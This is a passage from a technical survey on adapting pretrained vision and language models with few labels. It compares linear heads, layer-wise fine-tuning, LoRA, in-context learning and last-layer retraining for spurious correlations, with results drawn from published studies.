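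The ImageNet score also no longer separates strong models well. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% for a newer model, the same figure Siméoni and colleagues had measured for PE. Tests on other images are more informative. On iNaturalist 2021, a large collection of plant and animal species, DINOv3 reached 89.8%, ahead of PE's 87.0%. Averaged over 12 smaller data sets, it reached 93.0%, behind PE's 94.5%. In *Evaluating 2D and 3D-Aware Vision Foundation Models for Vehicle Attribute Recognition* (2026), linear heads on DINOv3 identified vehicle type with 97.7% accuracy and make and model with more than 93%, beating the best network from the work that introduced the data.

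A user with limited computing resources can choose a smaller version of the model with little loss of accuracy. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the largest version, with 6.7 billion weights, scores 90.4%, while versions with 300 million and 86 million weights score 90.2% and 89.3%.

Bensaid and colleagues give the most useful figures for small labelled sets. They measured frozen models on 11 image data sets, covering objects, textures, scenes, satellite pictures and human actions, with 1 to 16 labelled images per class. The heads for caption-trained models also used the class names, which these models can turn into features. The table shows average accuracy over the 11 data sets. CLIP is a caption-trained model from OpenAI, and a plus sign means the head used both models' features side by side.

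| Frozen model | Class names only | 1 image per class | 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, 86 million weights (no names) | – | 62.0% | 86.2% |
| CLIP, similar size | 65.3% | 71.1% | 81.4% |
| CLIP + DINOv3 | – | 74.8% | 87.2% |
| PE, similar size | 79.7% | 82.7% | 88.0% |
| PE + DINOv3 | – | 83.2% | 89.2% |
| PE, large version | 83.8% | 87.1% | 91.4% |

With eight images per class, DINOv3 reached 83.1%. Going from one image to eight added 21 points, and the next eight images added 3. A task with 20 images per class would probably gain little from more images, though an average over 11 data sets can differ greatly from the result on any one of them.

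Bensaid and colleagues explain the value of a class name with a simple model. Suppose that the features of a class's images scatter around its true average with variance σ², and the features computed from its name miss that average with variance τ². The best estimate of the average is then

(n·x̄ + κ·t)/(n + κ), with κ = σ²/τ²

Here x̄ is the average of the n labelled images, t is the name's features, and κ is the number of labelled images the name counts as. For caption-trained models, the measured κ is 4 to 8. With one image per class and κ = 4, the name gets 80% of the weight. With 20 images, it gets 17%, or 29% if κ = 8. The name therefore helps most when labels are scarcest, which is why DINOv3 does much worse than the other models with one image per class but catches up with more.

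Much of the recent research on small labelled sets has tried to adapt CLIP better, for instance by training small extra modules. The best of these methods reached 76.1% accuracy with one image per class and 86.8% with 16, about 5 points above a simple head on CLIP. Keeping the simple head but replacing CLIP with PE, a model of similar size, raised accuracy more, by 11.6 points with one image per class and 6.6 with 16. Bensaid and colleagues also rebuilt earlier methods on the large PE model's features, and none materially improved on the simple head. Elaborate adaptation seems useful mainly when the features are weak.

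### Reducing the features before fitting the head

A head for 10 classes may not need all 768 features. Kumar and colleagues tested reducing them with *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA), which finds directions in which the class averages are far apart compared with the spread inside each class. With C classes there are at most C − 1 such directions. The researchers fitted a logistic regression head to either all the features or the reduced ones.

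On two data sets of everyday objects with 500 training images per class, LDA improved accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and data set, by up to 4.5 points. On the bird photographs it lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. Kumar and colleagues conclude that LDA suits broad categories but throws away the subtle details that separate similar species. Their data allow a simpler explanation. The bird set has only about 30 training images per class, and LDA also did worse than the full features on everyday objects when they reduced the number of training images:

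| Images per class (CIFAR-100) | ResNet-18, all features | ResNet-18, LDA | ResNet-50, all features | ResNet-50, LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 66.8% | 62.9% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 58.8% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| 250 | 61.6% | 63.9% | 71.2% | 69.4% |
| 500 | 62.9% | 67.0% | 72.0% | 72.2% |

Kumar and colleagues advise against LDA below about 50 images per class. The threshold may be higher, since in the table LDA still lowered accuracy at 125 images per class for both models, and at 250 for ResNet-50. Kumar and colleagues also used the same penalty for every head, so some of LDA's gains with many images may come from a penalty that was too weak for the full features. Tuning the penalty might have given a similar improvement.

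LDA would fail in the example with 200 images and 768 features. The 200 feature lists span 199 dimensions around their overall average, but the differences within classes span only 190 of them. In the remaining nine directions, all 20 training images of a class fall on the same point. These directions are the best possible by LDA's criterion, but they would exist even if the labels were random. With this few images, it is safer to keep all the features and choose the penalty by cross-validation.

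## Deciding how many layers to retrain

More target labels can't make up for information that the frozen features lack. Retraining some of the feature layers on the target data can add that information, but it means fitting far more weights with the same labels.

The table shows the usual choices for adapting a vision transformer with 12 layers, 86 million weights and 768 features to a target task with ten classes. A *low-rank update* adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices.

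| What trains | Numbers to learn | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 7,690 | Works with very few labels, trains in seconds | Can't repair the features |
| Head and last layer | 7.1 million | Adapts the most specialised features | Earlier layers stay as they were |
| One chosen layer | 7.1 million | Suits a change that affects one stage of the network | Someone has to find the right layer |
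| Low-rank updates to all layers (rank 8) | 1.3 million | Adapts every layer cheaply | Limited capacity |
| All layers | 86 million | Can correct anything | Can also spoil good features |

By these counts alone, training every layer on 2,000 labelled images should fail. In practice it usually works better than training only the head.

### Twelve image data sets

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 networks pretrained on ImageNet on 12 data sets with 2,040 to 75,750 training images. For each of the 192 combinations, they fitted a logistic regression head on frozen features, fine-tuned the whole network, and trained the same architecture from scratch. Fine-tuning beat the frozen features in 179 cases. The gain was generally larger on larger data sets, but substantial even on the smallest, which has 20 photographs of each of 102 kinds of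 flower. Caltech-101 was the only data set with no significant difference on average between the two methods.

Fine-tuning also beat training from scratch in 189 cases, although the margin was small on cars and aircraft. Both methods train the same weights on the same labels and differ mainly in where the weights start, so the comparison shows how much the starting weights help when no layers are frozen.

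When Kornblith and colleagues cut the data sets down, the head on frozen features did as well as fine-tuning or better with 47 to 800 labelled images in total. With more images, fine-tuning did better. Fine-tuning also requires a learning rate and a penalty on the weights. The researchers chose these using validation images, and someone with 100 labels has few to spare for that.

In their experiments, some training settings, such as dropout and *label smoothing* (which replaces a target of 100% for the right class with a slightly lower one), changed a network's ImageNet accuracy by less than a point. But together they lowered the average accuracy of heads on its frozen features by about as much as switching from the best of the 16 networks to the worst. After fine-tuning, the effect was minor. So if a head on frozen features does poorly, the way the model was pretrained may be the cause,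 and in that case a different model or some fine-tuning can help.

### How fine-tuning can spoil good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain why training every layer can do harm. In a small example of the mechanism, an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is their sum. The pretrained feature is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is ideal, and the head multiplies it by a single weight v. In the target training data, x₂ is 0 in every example.

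A linear probe learns v = 1, which is right for all inputs. Full fine-tuning usually starts with a new head near v = 0, and the prediction on the training data is v·b₁·x₁. Gradient descent increases both v and b₁ until their product is 1, but b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is always 0 in the training data. With small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of −1, so training ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The training error is zero, but for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the network predicts 0.79 instead of 1.

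The damage comes from changing the features while the head is still wrong. Fitting the head first makes v equal to 1 before fine-tuning starts, so the error is zero and no weight changes. Real features are imperfect, so they will still change, but in response to much smaller errors.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this on six image tasks. They measured accuracy on new images like the training images and on ten *shifted* sets, which show the same classes in a different way. For example, they trained one network on sketches and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings.

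| Method | Images like the training set | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| All layers, starting from a random head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training the head before fine-tuning the whole network takes almost no extra computation and gave the best average in both columns. Plain fine-tuning beat training only the head on just two of the ten shifted test sets, both of which closely resemble the original data. It also did better when the pretrained features came from an older, weaker method, because there were fewer good features to damage.

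The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. In the theory, features change only in directions that occur in the training data, so the features of shifted images should move less. On a task with 17 kinds of animal, fine-tuning moved the features of images like the training images by 0.0188 on average, only about 13% more than those of shifted images (0.0167). The remedy, training the head first, had a much clearer effect, reducing the movement to about 0.001.

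Each training set in these tests had at least 20,000 images, so the tests don't show what happens with a few hundred. The problem is probably worse with so few, because a small set of images covers few of the directions in which inputs can vary. Even ordinary test images will therefore differ from it in ways that training never corrected for.

### When the first layers are the ones to retrain

People usually freeze the early layers and train the late ones. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found that the best layers to train depend on how the target data differ from the source data. They trained each network on a large source set, then retrained a single block of layers on a small target set with the same classes.

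| What changed in the target data | No retraining | All layers | Best single block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images became blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% (first) |
| Different members of each class, such as other vegetables | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% (middle) |
| Class numbers reversed, so that 0 became 9 | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% (head) |

For the first row, suppose every input x becomes Ax for some invertible matrix A. Replacing the first layer's weights B with BA⁻¹ undoes the change, so all later layers can stay as they are. Retraining only the head often can't undo it, because the frozen first layer may discard information that the head needs. For the last row, only the labels change, so the features are still right and only the head needs to change.

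A vision transformer from CLIP showed the same pattern on more realistic data. For tissue images from different hospitals, where lighting varies, training only the first layer gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for all layers and 87.5% for the last three. For satellite images from different regions, where the shapes and spacing of buildings vary, training only the last three layers gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all layers and 36.0% for the first.

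Lee, Chen and colleagues also tested a change they made themselves, adding noise to the weights of one block. When they damaged the first block, retraining only that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining everything and 33.7% for retraining only the head. When they damaged a later block or the head, retraining only the damaged part beat retraining everything by less than a percentage point. Choosing the right block therefore mattered most when the damage was near the input.

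On corrupted images, training only the first block did at least as well as full fine-tuning, even with one image per class, and its lead shrank as the number of images grew. Searching for the best block takes one training run per block and enough held-out images to compare the results. Most of the leads over full fine-tuning were between 1 and 4 points, and differences that small are hard to detect with 200 test images. With so few labels, it is better to choose the block based on how the data changed than to search for it.

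An automatic method needs only one run. It divides the size of each layer's gradient by the size of its weights and gives layers with a larger ratio a higher learning rate. The method matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven main tasks, but when the class numbers were reversed it reached only 87.7% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for retraining the head alone.

In all of these tasks, the source and target classes were the same, so the old head still worked or needed only a small correction. A task with new classes needs a new head, and these experiments don't show how much it would help to retrain the first layers too.

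### How many layers a text classifier needs

In *What Would Elsa Do?*, Lee, Tang and Lin (2019) froze the first N layers of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models pretrained to fill in missing words, and fine-tuned the rest. They tested the models on standard tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, or whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives BERT's accuracy on these two tasks and, for a third task, the correlation (× 100) between its ratings and human ratings of how similar two sentences are.

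| What trains in the 12-layer BERT | Sentiment | Does it follow? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 92.7 | 84.2 | 88.8 |
| Last three layers and output | 90.8 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| Output only | 84.9 | 56.4 | 78.1 |

Lee, Tang and Lin conclude that training about a quarter of the layers is enough to reach 90% of full quality on most tasks, while training only the output layer reaches 64% on average. In the 24-layer models, freezing 12 to 16 layers slightly improved sentiment classification.

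A threshold of 90% is lenient, since a model that scores 84.2% when fully trained would pass with 75.8%. The result for retraining the output layer alone probably understates how well that approach can do, because the experiments used the learning rate that suited the full model, at most 0.00005, and trained BERT for three passes over the data. On a task with about 3,700 training examples, that is roughly 700 steps. The training algorithm, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so no weight could move much more than 0.035. A logistic regression head fitted until it converges might do much better.

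The pretrained features also matter. With only the output layer trained, BERT's similarity score was 78.1 and RoBERTa's was 20.0, although RoBERTa was better on every task when fully trained. BERT's pretraining included predicting whether one sentence follows another, and RoBERTa's didn't, so RoBERTa probably didn't learn to collect the meaning of a whole sentence at the position the classifier reads. Its layers contained the information, and a little training was enough to bring it there.

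### Few directions among millions of weights

Fine-tuning BERT on a few thousand sentences works even though it has over a hundred million weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many of those weights' possible directions of change a task really needs. Their method writes the weights as

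θ = θ₀ + P·z

Here θ₀ holds the D pretrained weights, z is a list of d numbers with d far smaller than D, and P is a random linear map from d numbers to D. P never changes, so training can only adjust z. The measurement has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and record its score, say 85%.
2. Choose a value of d and a random P, set z to zero so that the model starts at θ₀, and train only z.
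3. Repeat for many values of d.
4. Find the smallest d that reaches 90% of the normal score, here 76.5%. This is the *intrinsic dimension* of the task for that model.

The large version of RoBERTa has 355 million weights, but it needed about 207 numbers to learn whether two sentences are paraphrases, a task with roughly 3,700 training examples. It needed 774 to learn whether two questions mean the same thing, a task with 363,000 examples. A random P is a crude choice, so a better one could probably work with fewer numbers.

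Changing every layer in 207 coordinated ways requires fitting only 207 parameters, while a plain two-class head on 1,024 features has 2,050. The number of layers retrained therefore doesn't determine how many parameters must be fit from the labels.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The dimensions fell throughout pretraining, even though it didn't include those tasks. Models with more weights generally had lower intrinsic dimensions. Pretraining seems to arrange the weights so that small changes in many directions are useful, and that a few hundred random directions can be combined into a good enough change.

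They connect this to the number of labels with a bound. For a model trained in this way on m examples, the error on new examples exceeds the training error by at most a constant times

√(d/m)

For the paraphrase task, √(207/3,700) is 0.24, and for the question task, √(774/363,000) is 0.05. Replacing d with all 355 million weights would raise the paraphrase figure above 300, which is uninformative because the quantity being bounded can't exceed 1. But the bound's constant is unknown, and the bound covers only models that train z. Ordinary fine-tuning can move the weights in all D directions, and Aghajanyan and colleagues don't prove that it stays near a small set of them.

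### Low-rank updates

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a practical way to restrict fine-tuning in every layer. It replaces each weight matrix W by

W + (α/r)·BA

W stays frozen. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, then B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, where r is the *rank*. The scaling factor α is fixed. With r = 16, A and B together have 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model. Training adjusts both A and B, unlike Aghajanyan's random P, so the update's directions are learned.

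Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 language models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in each case. On small and medium instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning from the same number of examples, under two conditions.

The LoRA update has to cover all layers, especially the fully connected blocks, which hold most of the weights. Many people apply LoRA only to the attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different words. This did worse than applying it to the fully connected blocks, even with about the same number of trainable weights (0.25 billion for attention and 0.24 billion for fully connected).

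The update also needs enough capacity for the data, which Thinking Machines Lab estimates roughly. A language model's training set contains about one bit of information per token (a word or piece of a word), and earlier research found that networks can store about two bits per weight. Completely memorising 1,000 worked answers of 5,000 tokens each would therefore take 5 million bits, or 2.5 million weights. A rank-1 update to all the matrices of the 8-billion-weight Llama already has 3 million, and learning the general pattern should take fewer weights than memorising the answers. When the data exceeded the update's capacity, LoRA learned more slowly than full fine-tuning, but its loss didn't stop at a fixed floor.

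The requirement is far lower for reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a reward for each answer. In one experiment with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, the rewards contained at most about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 update did as well as full fine-tuning.

LoRA also saves computing time. For an N × N matrix W, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per input, N² to compute the output and 2N² for the gradients. LoRA with rank r doesn't need the gradient of W, so it takes 2N² + 6Nr. With N = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA takes 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so comparing the two methods at the same learning rate is misleading. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* has instructions for reproducing the results.

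LoRA and full fine-tuning still differ. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared them on about 100,000 instruction examples and on about 20 billion tokens of raw text. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that LoRA falls behind on very large sets of raw text. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways, so models with the same loss on the target data could behave differently on other data.

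### A thousand examples and nothing frozen

A small labelled set can work even when no part of the network is frozen or restricted. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained all 32 billion weights of the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples. Each example was a difficult question, mostly in mathematics and science, with long written reasoning and an answer, both produced by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

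| Fine-tuning examples | AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | MATH500 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

The last three rows also cap the length of the model's reasoning, which keeps it from getting stuck in a loop. Using 59 times as many examples barely improved accuracy. On AIME, the difference between 50.0% and 53.3% is one problem.

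Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the trillions of tokens in the model's pretraining data already contained a great deal of reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples only activated an existing ability. Their automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 worked answers as correct, which fits this explanation, since the model can hardly have learned mathematics from them. It more likely learned to regularly write out a long line of reasoning before answering, which it could already do but usually didn't. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion, but from the same model, so it isn't independent support.

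The figure of 1,000 understates the data in two ways. The researchers selected the examples from 59,029 questions, discarding those that either of two Qwen models could already solve. Each example also trains the model to predict thousands of tokens, so 1,000 examples provide far more information than 1,000 class labels. More examples may still help with a different training recipe. DeepSeek trained a model of the same size on 800,000 reasoning examples, and it scored 72.6% on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could match that.

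The result also held with examples from another source. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes s1.1, a later family that uses reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 instead and includes several sizes of Qwen model.

Good starting weights reduce the number of labels needed, and freezing layers is one way to protect those weights. Kornblith and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning with training from scratch supports the link between starting weights and label savings for images. Small learning rates, few training steps and low-rank updates also keep a network close to its starting weights. Aghajanyan and colleagues' results suggest that this can be enough because a good solution for the new task is often close to those weights.

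### Learning from examples in the input

A language model can also learn a task without changing any weights, through *in-context learning*. The user puts a few solved examples into the model's input, followed by a new question, and the model infers the task from the examples. The examples affect the model's output only while they are in the input.

Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, calculated how many examples in-context learning takes in a simple model. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and its label is a function of a·x, where a is a hidden direction. The function is the same for all tasks, but the direction changes. Damian and colleagues' transfer result doesn't apply here because it requires the new task to reuse the old directions.

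Their *feature learner* has one simplified attention layer, which computes

u = (1/L) Σ y_l · (x₀ᵀ W x_l)

where x₀ is the new input, the sum runs over the L examples, and pretraining has learned the matrix W. When W is close to a multiple of the identity, u compares x₀ with the average of y·x over the examples. That average points roughly along a, with a random error of about √(d/L), so the number of examples has to be of order d. A separate function, also learned in pretraining, then turns u into a prediction. The examples only have to provide the direction, because the model already knows the shape of the function.

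A *kernel learner* first turns each input into a fixed list of features, such as all products of pairs of its coordinates, and then applies the attention layer. For d = 1,000, there are about half a million such products, and the learner has to estimate from the examples how each one relates to the label. Learning the degree-k part of the function takes on the order of d^k examples, as with the fixed features that Ghorbani and colleagues studied.

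The table applies their formulas to d = 1,000 and the test function from their experiments, in which three quarters of the variance comes from the linear part and one quarter from the quadratic part. Errors are shares of the label variance, assuming no noise and unlimited pretraining.

| Examples in the input | Feature learner | Kernel learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 14% | 34% |
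| 100,000 | 2% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 17% |

Pretraining has to be large and varied for this to work. The feature learner needs many more than d² pretraining inputs, each with its own set of examples, which means well over a million for d = 1,000. In a case with 32 input numbers and only 24 pretraining tasks, its predicted error was 3.5% on those tasks and 36% on new ones, even with unlimited pretraining data for the 24. The feature learner can also get worse when the input holds more examples than it did in pretraining, because the final function was fitted to a certain amount of noise in u, whereas the kernel learner always benefits from more examples.

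The function must also have a linear part, or the average of y·x contains no information about the direction. Gu and colleagues proved the results on the number of examples. Their results for limited pretraining rely on a non-rigorous method from physics, but agreed closely with their simulations. A real language model has many nonlinear layers and may use its examples more efficiently. Still, the comparison suggests that in-context learning, like a small trained head, depends on the features that pretraining has already learned.

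### A decision table

The number of layers to retrain depends on how much the target data differ from the source data, as well as on the number of labels. Medical scans are a common example of a large difference. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, note that models pretrained on ordinary photographs often do poorly on scans, which are often grey, noisy, low in contrast and three-dimensional. SAM, a general model for outlining objects, did badly on the pancreas and the spine until researchers fine-tuned it on medical images with expert labels or added small trainable modules.

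The table below is for classification.

| Labels per class | Close to the source data | Same classes, with one known change | Far from the source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Head only | The block nearest the change: first layers for image quality, head for labels | Head only, on a model pretrained on similar data if one exists |
| 10 to 100 | Head first, then try all layers at a low learning rate | The block nearest the change, compared with all layers | Head first, then low-rank updates or all layers |
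| Hundreds or more | Head first, then all layers | All layers, starting from the old head | All layers, compared with training from scratch |

The boundaries between rows are approximate. Kornblith and colleagues found that training only the head was competitive up to about 800 images in total, and Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues interpret the same experiments as showing that fine-tuning does better on every data set with more than about 30 images per class. The networks in those experiments date from 2018 or earlier. Better frozen features need less correction, so with a recent model, training only the head may remain the better choice on larger data sets than these. The right-hand column has the least evidence, particularly in its top row.

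Training only a classification head is not enough for a language model that has to write answers, because the head can only choose between a few classes. With a handful of examples, putting them in the input is the obvious first thing to try. With several hundred or more, low-rank updates to all layers are a reasonable default. Full fine-tuning is worth the extra compute and memory mainly when the data contain more than the low-rank updates can learn.

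In most cells, the first step is to fit a head and use its predictions on held-out images as the baseline for more elaborate methods. If a fine-tuned network beats the head by a margin that could easily be due to chance, the head is the safer choice.

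## Checking whether reused features suit the new task

A head trained on frozen features is a useful baseline even when its accuracy is too low, because how it fails shows what to change. The head may have too few labels, the features may lack information the task requires, or the head may rely too heavily on the wrong features. It is worth finding the cause before buying more labels.

### Telling the causes apart

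The best first check is the head's learning curve. If accuracy rises from 70% with 100 labels to 76% with 200 and 80% with 400, more labels will help the head. If accuracy instead goes from 70% to 71% and then to 71.2%, the features probably lack something the task needs, and a thousand more labels would do little for this head.

The head can also do much worse on one group of inputs, such as photographs taken at night, even when its average performance is good. To find the cause, one can fit a new head to equal numbers of examples from every group. If the new head does well on the weak group, the features already contained the necessary information and the old head's weights were the problem.

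| What happens | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy still rises with each doubling of the labels | Too few labels for the head | Label more examples |
| The curve flattens early, at too low an accuracy | Features lack information | Try another pretrained model, or retrain some feature layers |
| One group does badly, but a new head fitted to balanced data recovers it | The old head's weights | Keep the features and replace the head |
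| One group does badly with the new head too | Features lack information about that group | Fine-tune on data that include the group, or change the model |

A flat curve can have other explanations. If 10% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier scores about 90%, so it helps to recheck the labels of some images the head gets wrong. The features may also contain the information in a form that a linear head can't use. Training a small two-layer head on the same features tests for this, if there are enough labels. With generic fixed features, Ghorbani and colleagues' theory predicts long plateaus between jumps, so a curve that covers a narrow range of label counts may flatten only temporarily.

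The most direct check is to change the features and keep everything else the same. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) has a small example with 30 labelled target images. A linear head on frozen features from a toy network reached 69.5% accuracy, while one on the 512 features of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet reached 98.1% with the same images. The 30 labels were therefore enough, and the toy network's features had limited the accuracy.

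### When the head relies on the wrong features

Networks often learn *spurious correlations*, cues that accompany the right answer in the training data without determining it. The Waterbirds data set consists of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of land or water, with about 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50 that starts from ImageNet weights and trains on these images has an average accuracy of 98.1% when each combination of bird type and background is weighted by its frequency in training, but its accuracy on the worst combination is only 74.9%.

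Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested the features and the head separately. They first replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. This raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. It raised another's from 38.4% to 94%, although that network's training data had always paired each type of bird with the same type of background. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the other two had learned to recognise the birds almost as well. They had also learned the backgrounds, and their heads used both.

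Kirichenko and colleagues therefore froze the feature layers, discarded the head and fitted a new one by logistic regression to a small set of held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. There were fewer images than features, so they used a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The table shows the accuracy before and after this refitting.

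| Task | Spurious cue | Worst group, old head | Worst group, new head | Average, old head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond or not (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MultiNLI) | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Is a comment toxic? (CivilComments) | Mentions of religion, gender or race | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

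Average accuracy drops a little because the shortcut works on most images that resemble the training data. The worst-group results are close to those of Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, while the new head needs group labels only for the small held-out set.

Kirichenko and colleagues also used the balanced Waterbirds images to retrain more of the network from random weights. Accuracy in the worst group was 93.1% when they retrained the head or the last two layers, 90.7% with the last block of layers and 35.6% with the whole network. The images that were enough to train a head were therefore far too few to train the features.

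The method fails when the features lack the information the new task needs. Without ImageNet pretraining, the Waterbirds network reached only 53.9% accuracy on its worst group even with a new head, because a few thousand images were not enough to learn good bird features. On the much larger CelebA dataset, worst-group accuracy without pretraining was 85.0%. In another test, each image had a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, and the digit predicted the vehicle perfectly. The network used only the digit, and its features were about as good for telling cars from trucks as those of a network trained only on digits, which gave 61.4% accuracy. When the digit matched the vehicle in only 99% of images, a new head could recover the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on the vehicles alone.

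A new head can only reweight the features the network already computes. A network trained on ImageNet classified images with conflicting cues by shape instead of texture in 21.4% of cases. Fitting a new head to images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training all the layers on those images gave 81.4%.

Kirichenko and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% on CivilComments when they fitted the new head to held-out examples, but 58.0% when they fitted it to examples that the feature layers had already trained on. Presumably the network had partly memorised those examples, so its features separated them more cleanly than new ones. Anyone who fine-tunes a network and then refits the head should therefore set some labelled examples aside for the head.

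*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) still calls retraining the last layer the state of the art for this problem. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that whitening, which gives the features equal variance in every direction, also makes linear probes more robust.

### A skin-cancer test of the new head

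Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the method on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the 14,445 benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the 1,914 malignant cases do. A network could therefore learn that a patch means no cancer. To fit a new head, they needed malignant images with patches, which didn't exist, so they pasted patches onto 60 malignant images for the balanced set and 479 for the test set.

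| Group | Old head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| All images | 90.1% | 87.4% |

The new head finds many more cancers but also raises more false alarms. Le and colleagues looked at which parts of each image activated individual features. Some features responded only to the lesion, and some only to the patch or other irrelevant areas. Others responded to the lesion when it was alone but switched to the patch when one was present. The new head set 96% of its weights to zero and dropped many of the patch features, but it kept some of these mixed ones. A linear head cannot separate the lesion signal from the patch signal when a single feature combines them. Le and colleagues show only a few examples of mixed features and caution that such activation maps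 may be inaccurate.

In the table, the old head missed about as many cancers without a patch as with one, so the patch can't explain most of its misses. A simpler explanation is that 88% of the training images were benign, which would make any head less likely to predict cancer, as with the rare classes in Kang and colleagues' experiments. The balanced set corrects both this imbalance and the link between patches and benign lesions. The new head also does better on both classes when there is a patch, which is odd because a patch gives no useful information about the lesion. Every patch on a malignant image was pasted on, so the new head may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. Balancing a set by editing images can introduce a new spurious cue while removing the old one.

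### When the target data can teach the features

Unsuitable features matter less if there is enough target data for the network to learn its own. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested how much is enough by training the same detector, built on a ResNet-50, from ImageNet weights and from random weights. They used COCO, a set of photographs in which people have marked about seven objects per image. The detector has to draw a box around each object and name it. Its score, average precision (AP), runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both correct names and accurate boxes.

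| COCO training images | AP with pretraining | AP from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

On training sets as small as 10,000 images, pretraining shortened training but did not reduce the number of labels needed. Training from scratch takes longer because the network also has to learn edges and textures. On the full set, the network trained from scratch was still 3.5 points behind after 180,000 steps and caught up only after about 540,000. A comparison that stopped at the usual fine-tuning schedule would wrongly attribute the gap to better features. On the smaller sets, He and colleagues chose training settings that suited the pretrained network and used the same ones from scratch, so the ties came from comparisons that, if anything, slightly favored pretraining.

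With 1,000 images, the network trained from scratch fitted its training data as well as the pretrained one but scored about a third as high on new images. Tuning its settings separately raised its score only to 5.4. The 1,000 images were too few to single out features that generalise.

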